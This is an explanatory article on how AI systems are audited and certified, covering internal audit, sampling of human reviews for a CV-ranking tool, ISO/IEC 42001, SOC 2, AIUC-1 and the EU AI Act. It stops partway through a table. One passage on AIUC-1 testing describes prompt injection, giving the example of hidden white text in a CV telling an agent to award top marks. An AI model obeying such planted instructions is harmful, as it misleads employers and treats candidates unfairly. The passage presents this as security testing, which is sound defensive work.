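# AI audits: how they work and how they help organisations manage risk and comply with AI law

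## Internal audit of AI

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it. The auditor compares the evidence with audit criteria, which are the laws, standards or company policies that should govern the system, and reports the findings. Outside auditors do some of this work, but an organisation can also audit itself.

In an internal audit, some of an organisation's employees, or a firm it hires, check the work of the others and report their findings to the board. Engineers also check AI systems, usually in far more technical detail, but they differ from internal auditors mainly in whom they report to. Internal auditors explain this difference using the three lines model.

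### The three lines model

Managers and operating staff form the first line. They run the system, own its risks and operate its controls, which are steps meant to prevent or catch failures. Specialists in risk, compliance or security form the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line. They judge whether the whole arrangement works, report to the board, and make no management decisions.

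The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, popularised the three lines model in 2013, though British regulators had noticed ten years earlier that many financial firms already worked this way, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). The current version, in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from 8 July 2026 and keeps the basic structure. In a survey reported in the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% of organisations used the model to divide work between their risk specialists and auditors.

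Suppose a company sells employers a tool for ranking CVs. It hosts the tool itself, and its own staff review the applications that the tool would reject. Those reviewers and the engineers are the first line. A compliance officer who writes the bias-testing policy and chases the engineers for results is in the second line. The internal auditor checks all of them, including the compliance officer.

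Some teams do not fit neatly into one line. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Norman Marks objects that the 2026 wording for the second line fits almost anyone with expertise. An information security team, for instance, designs and operates controls and also monitors other people's. An AI safety team that builds output filters and also signs off product launches would have a similar mix of roles. Marks doubts that the model changes any decision a board takes, but it does settle at least one, because the team that built the filters may not audit them.

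The auditor's independence depends on who controls the auditor's job. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) separates functional reporting (who approves the audit plan and sets the head of audit's pay) from administrative reporting (who handles expenses and daily matters). Of the heads of audit who answered, 85% reported functionally to an audit committee, a board or a similar body. In listed and privately held companies, however, they mostly reported administratively to the chief financial officer. 86% had duties outside internal audit; about a third were responsible for enterprise risk management, which is second-line work. The IIA asks for safeguards in such cases, and the obvious one is to have somebody else audit that area.

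A developer's own testing does not count as internal audit, however good it is. The engineers at the CV company may measure the ranking model's accuracy on thousands of applications, but they report to the manager who wants to release it, and their testing is itself one of the controls an auditor has to examine. The auditor needs to find out whether they tested the version that went into service, who chose the pass mark, whether anyone changed it after seeing the results, and what happened to the tests that failed. Work by a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) does not count as internal audit either if the team reports to the head of product.

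The two kinds of check also have different purposes. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a system can pass ordinary engineering quality assurance, and be perfectly reliable, while falling short of what the organisation has publicly promised about ethics. An auditor who has checked how the engineers ran their tests can still save a good deal of work by using the results. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes its professional standards, which require the head of audit to consider relying on the work of others who provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system or control works as it should.

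### An engagement, step by step

An audit of AI starts with a list of the company's AI systems, since auditors cannot rank or sample systems they do not know about. ECIIA's *The AI Act* (2025), a guide from the European confederation of internal audit institutes, advises companies to build a registry of every AI system they use or put on the market. To make the list, a company needs a definition of AI. The EU AI Act, a European Union law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, excludes systems that only follow rules their developers wrote, so the CV company would have to decide whether its old hand-written keyword filter belongs on the list, and apply the same decision in every department. Patel, in *5 top takeaways from the EU AI Act*, quotes an EY manager's warning that a very broad definition leaves it unclear which systems to monitor.

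A registry that each department fills in will miss tools that staff adopt without approval, such as a public chatbot into which a recruiter pastes CVs. It can also miss AI features that a supplier switches on in a routine update. Auditors look for both in expense claims, sign-in records, network logs and supplier contracts. They also ask staff, preferably after management has promised not to punish honest answers. The gap between recorded and actual use is probably wide. Among the companies in ECIIA's survey that had deployed AI or were doing so, 64% were using or introducing generative AI and 44% had internal rules for it. The whole survey covered little more than 40 companies, so these percentages rest on a couple of dozen. Bought-in systems need as much attention as those built in-house, as Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) advises.

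The auditors next rank the AI systems by risk to decide where to spend their time. ECIIA warns that the AI Act's risk categories are legal definitions, not a risk analysis. A model that forecasts a company's cash could ruin the company if it failed, yet still fall in the Act's lowest category. So auditors need two rankings, one by legal category and one by how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. They also have to record the company's legal role for each system. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that only uses a system is a deployer, but it can become a provider, with much heavier duties, if it changes the system significantly or sells it under its own trademark.

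Suppose the ranking tool comes first. The auditor then sets the scope to cover the tool as it ran from April to June and the human review of rejected candidates, but not the training data, which will have its own audit in the autumn. The auditor writes down these exclusions because a board member who reads "we audited the ranking tool" will otherwise assume that the audit covered everything.

The auditor next sets the criteria, before any testing, so that nobody can fit them to the results. For the human review, the main criterion is the company's policy that a trained reviewer reads every application the tool would reject, before the rejection goes out, and records a decision with a reason. The auditor might add a clause from a customer contract, the AI Act's rules on human oversight, or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A promise to be "fair" can serve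 as a criterion only after somebody has turned it into a specific requirement that the auditor can check against records.

The auditor then tests the design of the control, meaning whether it would work if everybody followed the policy exactly. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one application from upload to rejection and watches what the reviewer sees and does. The auditor might find that the screen shows the tool's low score in red above the CV, or that the reviewer can confirm a rejection with one click but needs a supervisor to reverse it. Each reviewer might also have 400 applications to get through in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, without a break. Any of these could make the control ineffective even when reviewers follow the policy, and then there is little point in testing how consistently they follow it.

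### Testing the review of rejected candidates

If the design is sound, the auditor tests operation by checking whether people did the review throughout the period. Suppose the tool marked 12,000 applications for rejection between April and June. The auditor first defines a failure as a missing record, a record dated after the rejection letter, or a reviewer who lacked the training. The auditor then draws 59 of those applications at random and looks for a review record in each.

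If a share *p* of all the applications are failures, the chance that *n* random draws contain none is close to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 draws, that gives

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If the control failed in 5% of cases or more, a random sample of 59 with no failures would turn up less than one time in twenty. Auditors express this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is just too small, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. The 95% describes how reliably the method detects a bad control, not the probability that this particular control is sound, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

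Even with this result, the failure rate could be just under 5%, which would mean almost 600 people whom the tool turned down without a proper review. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean records. A sample of 59 is enough for the 5% bound only if every record is clean. With one failure, confidence that the rate is below 5% drops to about 80%, so an auditor who wants to allow for one failure should plan for 93 records from the start.

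The arithmetic also requires the auditor to draw the sample from the tool's own log of rejections. The reviewers' log would be easier to get, but it omits applications that nobody reviewed, so a sample from it could hardly ever find the most important failure.

Even if all 59 records pass, the auditor learns almost nothing about the quality of the reviews. The test shows only that a trained person opened each file in time and entered a decision with a reason. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each CV, agrees with the tool every time and pastes in the same sentence would still pass. The sample also provides little evidence about particular groups of candidates. If people over 60 make up 3% of those rejected, about two of the 59 records will be theirs, so the auditor could miss serious neglect of that group.

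To test the quality of the reviewers' work, the auditor can compare the time they spent on each file and check how often they overruled the tool. A rate of zero over three months is suspicious, though it could also mean that the tool is good. Having a second reviewer judge a sample of CVs without seeing the score or the first decision gives better evidence. Perhaps the best test is to plant some applications from plainly qualified candidates, give them artificially low scores, and count how many of those scores the reviewers overrule. This takes more work than checking records, and somebody has to decide what a qualified candidate looks like.

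The auditor writes up each finding by comparing the evidence with the criterion and explaining the cause and likely harm. In this case, the finding might state that reviewers recorded a decision in all 59 cases, that half of the reviews took less than ten seconds, that the policy requires reviewers to read the application, and that the daily quota makes this impossible. Management replies with a remedy, a date and the name of the person responsible. When the date comes, the auditor draws a new sample from the weeks since the change, because a manager's assurance is not evidence that the problem is fixed. If management chooses to accept the risk instead, the auditor makes sure that the board knows.

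### From SMACTR to current guidance

Much of this is ordinary audit practice that predates AI. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, made the best-known early attempt to adapt it to AI. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance to build a procedure called SMACTR, named after its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose and intended uses, and anticipate harms | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
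| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved; begin listing ways the system could fail | Stakeholder map; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and note gaps | Design checklist; model cards (how a model was built and performs); datasheets (how a dataset came about) |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail; rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Adversarial test results; ethical risk chart |
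| Reflection | Compare the results with the organisation's principles and plan repairs | Mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues applied the audit stages to two imaginary clients. The first wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The audit found that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belonged to people aged 45 or younger, and that the smile detector worked less well for some groups. The likely remedies were more varied data and a trigger that stays off until the user opts in. The second client wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, and the audit might end with the company dropping the project. Because both cases are invented, they show how the procedure works but cannot show how often it would catch a real harm.

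SMACTR audits take place before launch, when a team can still abandon a product, whereas the test of the 59 records needs a system already in use. Parts of SMACTR also do not quite count as audit under the IIA's current position. Its auditors may write missing documents themselves, and they draw up the mitigation plan with the engineers. An auditor who wrote a model card is badly placed to vouch for it a year later. According to Doug Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the current position is that internal auditors may advise as well as give assurance, provided they do not take over management's responsibilities or decisions.

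The IIA's AI Auditing Framework replaced a 2017 version. According to the IIA's *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing*, it covers the governance, management and auditing of AI, and helps auditors assess an organisation's AI strategy, among other things. Only members can read the full text. In August 2026, IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced a set of practical tools to accompany the framework.

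ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, publishes an AI Audit Toolkit, a library of controls drawn from existing frameworks and laws and arranged by the stages of an AI system's life. In February 2026, it revised its general IT Audit Framework for the first time since 2020. The new edition includes ISACA's guidance on auditing AI (CPA Practice Advisor, *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework*) and an updated guideline on audit sampling (BriefGlance, *ISACA Updates Audit Framework to Address AI, Digital Trust*, 2026). ISACA also offers experienced auditors a credential in AI audit.

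Auditors can use this kind of guidance to decide where to look and which controls to expect, but it doesn't specify how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be before they can call it acceptable. Raji and colleagues raised this question in 2020. Safety engineers work with a defined threshold of tolerable risk, while in most AI audits someone in the company still has to choose one.

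### How many functions do this, and with what skills

It is hard to establish how many internal audit functions have examined an AI system. The *Pulse* survey, which 373 North American heads of audit answered between October and December 2025, divides audit plans into fourteen areas, none of which is AI. Cybersecurity takes up 9% of the average plan and other IT 8%. Any audits of AI must be counted under those areas or under compliance and operations. The share of heads of audit who called their funding insufficient rose from 22% to 30% in a year.

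There is more evidence on skills, though it comes mostly from people rating themselves. In ECIIA's survey, 70% of respondents had an internal audit function of fewer than ten full-time staff, and 48% had no auditor who specialised in IT. Yet 71% said they had a good or fair understanding of what auditing AI involves. An auditor can have that understanding without being able to test a ranking model, so the 48% figure seems more informative. In the same survey, 56% reported a low understanding of the AI Act.

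The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud* reports a late-2025 survey of 373 North American audit leaders on a narrower topic, detecting fraud that uses AI. In the survey, 62% called their teams unprepared or minimally prepared, 57% lacked suitable tools and 55% lacked staff with the right skills. Spotting a fake invoice is a different job from auditing a model, so these figures are at best a hint of how prepared teams are to audit AI.

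AuditBoard's *Focus on the Future 2026* surveyed 213 internal audit leaders, according to SecurityInformed. Only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% of organisations had not yet defined a risk appetite or governance framework for AI, which leaves auditors without enough criteria to audit against. In a separate AuditBoard poll of more than 800 people, reported by Patel, 11% felt mostly prepared for the AI Act and 38% not prepared at all. AuditBoard sells audit software and benefits when auditors are worried. It also partnered with the Foundation on the fraud survey and, under its new name Optro, on the *Pulse*, so it was involved in every one of these five surveys except ECIIA's, which is the smallest. The surveys agree that audit teams have too few people and too little technical skill, but I would not rely on any single percentage.

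### Can employees judge their employer?

Auditors who work for a company share its interests, and this long-standing objection to internal audit applies with some force to AI. Internal auditors want the company to do well, may own its shares, and work alongside the people whose systems they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge these shared interests and warn that an audit can become an exercise in managing the company's reputation. A frank report is unwelcome when the company is relying on the AI product for next year's revenue.

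The usual argument for internal audit is that employees see more than outsiders. An external auditor often has only the system's outputs to work with, because companies withhold training data and intermediate versions of the model as trade secrets. Internal auditors can ask for all of this material and interview the people who made the choices. They can also do so before launch, when a finding can still prevent harm. Because they stay at the organisation, they can follow up on their findings. An auditor who reported a problem with the reviewers' quota, for example, can check six months later whether management changed it, and will remember what the managers first said.

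Access determines what an internal auditor can find out, but it doesn't answer the objection that the auditor may be afraid to report it. Only the reporting line addresses that objection, and only in part. If the board approves the audit plan and sets the head of audit's pay, a chief technology officer cannot easily suppress a finding. But a finance chief who approves the auditor's expenses and headcount can still apply subtler pressure. The three lines model also doesn't protect an auditor from a board that does not want to hear about problems.

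External auditors have a similar problem, since the company they examine usually pays them, but they can write for readers outside the company. An internal audit report goes only to the board unless the company releases it. The internal auditor is probably the best person for a director to ask whether the human review works. But if the report stays private, a rejected candidate or an employer deciding whether to buy the tool cannot know what the auditor found or whether the company acted on it.

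## Certification and assurance reports

An employer choosing a CV-ranking tool cannot read the supplier's internal audit reports, but it can ask for a certificate or an assurance report. Outside auditors produce both for readers like the employer. A certifier checks how an organisation manages its AI against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. For an assurance report, an accountant examines a set of controls and gives a written opinion on them, usually with a description of the tests. Most companies that buy either do so voluntarily.

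### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It was the first international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its AI work. It has the same layout as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes.

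Suppose the CV company wants a certificate. Clause 4 requires it to work out whom its AI affects and which activities the management system will cover. Under clause 5, its senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 requires the company to assess risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, regular management reviews and internal audits, so a company without any internal audit cannot pass. Clause 10 requires the company to correct what goes wrong.

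An annex lists 38 controls. They cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the stages of a system's life, data, transparency and dealings with suppliers and customers, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models. A company need not adopt all 38. It writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the rest.

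Like the guidance for internal auditors, the standard does not set a limit on acceptable risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the limit has to come from the context, a contract or the law. The CV company might investigate only when its tool shortlists men at twice the rate of women, while a competitor investigates when the rates differ by a tenth. Both can hold the same certificate if they test as often as they promised and act on the results.

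### Who checks the certifier

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, as the think tank CEPA points out. In most countries a firm with no credentials can sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a careful buyer looks for the mark of an accreditation body, which assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial. These bodies include UKAS in the United Kingdom, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in North America.

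Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so a buyer in Canada can rely on a certificate from a certifier that UKAS accredited. Global Accreditation Cooperation has run this mutual recognition arrangement since January 2026, when it replaced two older bodies, according to TRECCERT. TRECCERT certifies individuals, so a consultant can hold a personal ISO/IEC 42001 credential while working for a company that has no certificate.

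Accreditation bodies judge certifiers of all management systems by a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006 for those that certify AI management systems. It sets requirements for what auditors must know about AI, how certifiers handle conflicts of interest, and what a certificate must contain. One compulsory annex covers audit time. Without it, a certifier could underbid its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) cites the newness of the market as a reason for specifying the competence auditors need. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its accredited certificate in November 2024, before the standard was published in July 2025, so the final text cannot have governed the earliest audits.

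### From scope statement to recertification

The company first writes a scope statement, naming the activities, products and sites that its management system covers. The certifier uses this statement to plan the audit and work out how long it will take. Some companies then pay for a trial audit, which KPMG (2025) calls a pre-audit.

Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit reports, and judge whether the company is ready for Stage 2. If the CV company has never audited itself, the auditors will probably tell it to do so before they return.

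In stage 2, the auditors visit the company, or do part of the work remotely, to test whether people follow the documents. They might pick five changes to the ranking model from the past year and ask to see the risk assessment, test results and approval for each. They would also ask an engineer what would make her stop a release.

Auditors who have a few days to assess a whole management system can check only a few records for each control. Five clean records show only that the failure rate is below about 45%, at the same 95% confidence that the internal auditor reached with 59. Certifiers rely instead on checking many controls that support one another, and on returning each year.

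If the company does not meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. One missing approval among the five changes would probably be minor. If nobody had assessed the ranking tool's impact on candidates, the nonconformity would be major, because the omission would cast doubt on whether the management system works. Before the certifier can issue a certificate, the company has to correct any major nonconformities and the auditors have to check the corrections. For minor ones, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

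A certificate typically lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit of part of the management system in each of the next two years, then audit the whole system again before the certificate expires. Between visits, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning the auditors reported no problems in what they examined.

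### Leaving out the riskiest system

Suppose the CV company also sells a job advert writer and a chatbot that answers candidates' questions about holidays and parking. Its sales staff want a certificate in time for a spring tender. The records for these two smaller products are in good order but those for the ranking tool are not, so the company writes the scope statement as "development and support of the advert writer and the candidate chatbot". The auditors find no major nonconformities, and the certificate is valid, but it does not cover the ranking tool.

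The company then puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website, above a picture of the ranking tool. An employer that sees only the website will assume that the certificate covers the tool, and would have to ask for the certificate and read its scope to learn that it does not. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a company from using the certifier's mark in a way that suggests a product has passed, but enforcement depends on someone noticing the website and complaining.

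A scope can also name the right product but leave out the dangerous part. If it covers "design and development of the ranking tool", it leaves out the company's own staff, who review the applications the tool would reject. The internal auditor found that half of those reviews took less than ten seconds, but a certifier who kept to this scope would have no reason to look at them.

Limiting the scope is normal and often sensible, since a large company could hardly prepare everything at once. When AWS announced its certificate, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers could not have relied on the certificate for any other AWS service. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises executives to find out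 which safeguards the assessor examined and what it left out. Schellman sells such assessments, but buyers can follow this advice for free by reading the scope statement.

### Why the NIST framework has no certificate

Many American organisations use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing and tracking the mapped risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and what to do about them.

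Each function is divided into outcomes, which an organisation may pursue however it chooses. The outcomes are voluntary and NIST set no required minimum, so an auditor has no fixed line between passing and failing. NIST has also not set up a system of approved assessors. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* lists the framework as guidance with no direct route to certification.

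A supplier that calls itself "NIST certified" for AI risk is claiming a certification that NIST does not offer. It could truthfully say that it follows the NIST framework, and could hire an assessor to check. The supplier and the assessor would first have to agree which of the framework's outcomes apply and what evidence would show that the supplier has achieved them. Many organisations use the NIST framework to decide how to assess a particular system, and ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure that the assessment is carried out.

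### Accountants' opinions

In an attestation engagement, an accountant examines something other than financial statements, such as a company's security controls, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The level of assurance determines how much a reader can rely on that conclusion.

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The accountant gives it after an examination, which involves testing enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for instance that the controls worked effectively in all material respects. Limited assurance comes from a review, a smaller job that consists mostly of asking questions and comparing figures. It supports a weaker conclusion, that the accountant is not aware of anything that needs a material correction. The AI Assurance Levels, a four-grade scale proposed for audits of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models),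 also separate audits by how much confidence they can give.

At the CV company, an accountant doing a review might ask the compliance officer how staff check rejected applications, then compare the number of rejections each month with the number of checks recorded. If there were 4,000 rejections in May but only 3,000 recorded checks, the accountant would notice. But if there were 4,000 records and staff had created 500 of them after the rejection letters went out, the totals would match and the review could easily miss the problem. An accountant doing an examination would open a sample of records and compare their dates with those of the letters.

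SOC 2 is the best-known attestation report on technology suppliers. Licensed accountants assess the controls over an organisation's information systems against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppliers usually share the report only with customers and prospective customers. A type 2 report generally gives them far more information than a certificate does, because it describes each test and any failures the accountant found.

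The rules for SOC 2 are changing. The AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until mid-January 2027, according to its *Journal of Accountancy*. It is also revising the underlying attestation standards, including those for examinations and reviews, but had not issued final versions by late August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

An employer can learn little from a clean SOC 2 report about whether a ranking tool is fair, because its criteria cover matters such as security and confidentiality. Accountants would like to cover more. In the Journal of Accountancy, Robert Seamans of New York University proposed a new role of "AI auditor", giving the example of a system that goes through résumés. According to the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025), the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart urged accountants in a 2025 report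 to help develop the criteria for AI assurance. Until such criteria exist, an accountant can give an opinion on whether the CV company tests for bias every month, as it promised, but has no agreed basis for an opinion on whether the tool is fair. PwC UK (2025) already sells independent assurance over AI controls, which it keeps separate from its advisory work.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly retests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched a certification called AIUC-1 in 2025. The certification is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools, and it includes tests of how they behave. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An auditor collects evidence once a year and writes the report. AIUC does the technical testing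 every quarter.

In one of the tests, called prompt injection, the tester hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a CV might contain white text on a white background instructing the agent to give the candidate top marks. KPMG (2026) put one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, through more than 900 tests, including prompt injection, to obtain the certificate. The number of tests means little without the number of failures and the pass mark. If an agent passed all 900 tests, the arithmetic used earlier would put its failure rate below about 0.33%, but only if the tests were a random sample of the attacks it will meet. Nobody can draw such a sample, because attackers keep inventing new attacks.

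In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The accountant examines the supplier's general controls, and AIUC-1 certification adds tests of the agent and quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. They are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

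Retesting can catch changes that a supplier makes between annual audits. If a supplier passes in January and switches to a new model in February, an annual auditor will not see the new model for eleven months, but a quarterly tester should see it by April. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A narrow scope can mislead buyers, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The Zeno.FM episode *AIUC-1*, which features an AIUC co-founder and a representative of Schellman, presents certification as passing or failing thousands of adversarial scans. But Zeltser finds that suppliers can satisfy some controls in two of the six areas, safety and society, with documents alone.

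AIUC also writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. But the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, and the more of the risk other insurers there carry, the weaker that incentive becomes.

| | What the auditor examines | Who approves the auditor | What a buyer can see |
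| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system, within the stated scope | A national accreditation body | A certificate with its scope |
| NIST framework | Nothing, unless the organisation arranges a check | Nobody | The organisation's own account |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an information system | Accountancy licensing bodies | An opinion, with test results in a type 2 report |
| AIUC-1 | A chosen AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC | A certificate, and the audit report and retest results on request |

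### How many certificates, and who wants them

Nobody seems to have published a reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source for such figures is ISO's annual survey. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists the survey's totals for sixteen standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The international database CertSearch cannot provide a reliable count either, because DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not require its certifiers to use it and warns that uploading the data may break accreditation law.

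The number of accredited certifiers is easier to track, though there is no overall total for them either. Canada's accreditation body had approved its first certifier, MHM Advisory, by September 2025 (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). BSI, the British standards body, had gained accreditation from UKAS and RvA by November (ITWeb, 2025, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*). ANAB accredited DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026) and BSI in March (BSI, 2026), and Italy's Accredia had accredited Bureau Veritas by July. Others are waiting, including a Taiwanese firm that ANAB lists as having applied in November 2025.

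BSI, which sells both the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and certificates for it, published research in which 26% of organisations reported taking steps to align with the standard. Those steps might be as little as buying a copy of it.

Where no law requires a certificate, customers appear to be the main reason to get one. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists procurement requirements among the uses of certification, and Zeltser tells suppliers that the clearest reason to pursue AIUC-1 would be buyers asking for it. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to STAR, its public registry of suppliers, so that businesses can look up which suppliers hold it. CEN-CENELEC summarises a survey of 861 users of all kinds of standards, who gave supplier requirements and regulation among their reasons for using them, though quality and safety came first. These sources show that an AI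 certificate can help a supplier win business, but not how often, because none gives the number of tenders that require one.

There is less evidence that insurers drive demand. Some insurers have begun to offer cover for AI, and Deloitte, EY and PwC are building AI assurance services to meet what they describe as growing client demand, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. AIUC links its insurance directly to its certificate, but one company's business model does not show that insurers in general ask for certificates or charge less to companies that have them.

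### Does a certified organisation have safer AI?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a documented process for finding and treating AI risks, and that an auditor has checked the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certifier's auditors do not have to run CVs through the ranking tool to see whom it rejects. The CV company could test the tool, find that it marks down older candidates, record the risk, and have a director sign a form accepting it for another year. That paperwork could satisfy the auditors even though the tool would still mark down older candidates.

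The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, instead guides assessors step by step through the technical properties of a single AI system, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) tries to combine technical assessment with ISO/IEC 42001 audits for AI that controls physical machines. It adds a separate technical diagnosis to each audit result, leaving the original result unchanged. It applies this method to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The accident happened before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it cannot count as a failure of certification.

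An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. The standard is now also a European standard, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, but European standards bodies wrote a separate one, EN 18286, for the Act's quality management rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will have done much of the work but will not gain the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it meets the requirements.

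Defenders of certification present its focus on process as an advantage. They can argue that a test result describes one version of a model, while a good process also applies to the next version and to systems the company has not built yet. Sartoretto, writing for Canada's accreditation body, stresses that the standard covers policy, roles and controls instead of a single tool. Applying the standard can also lead a company to introduce new checks. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK mapped ISO/IEC 42001 onto its existing management systems and set up monitoring for an assistant built on a language model when it introduced the assistant. ISO also allows the certificate to be used as one part of a scheme that certifies an AI product.

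This is a reasonable case for expecting some benefit, but there is very little evidence of how large it is. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. But a company can gain trust without making its AI any safer, for example if buyers misread a scope statement. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption itself thin, since accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025. A convincing study would compare errors and injuries at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies, and would allow for the likelihood that careful companies are the first to apply.

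## How high-risk systems are assessed under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is optional for the CV company, but conformity assessment will be mandatory. This procedure shows whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, and providers must complete it before they put the system on the EU market. The rule will apply to the ranking tool from 2 December 2027. The company will assess the tool itself, without an outside inspection.

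### What makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that looks for tumours in scans usually qualifies. A convenience feature in a device qualifies only if its failure would endanger somebody.

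Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the ranking tool is high-risk. The company's tool that writes job adverts is not high-risk, but it would be if it also chose who sees each advert.

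A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The CV company therefore can't use it, even though a person reviews every application the tool would reject, because scoring candidates on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system.

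### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds a duty to run a quality management system.

| Article | What the provider must do | An example from the ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Decide before testing how large a gap between groups would stop a release |
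| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
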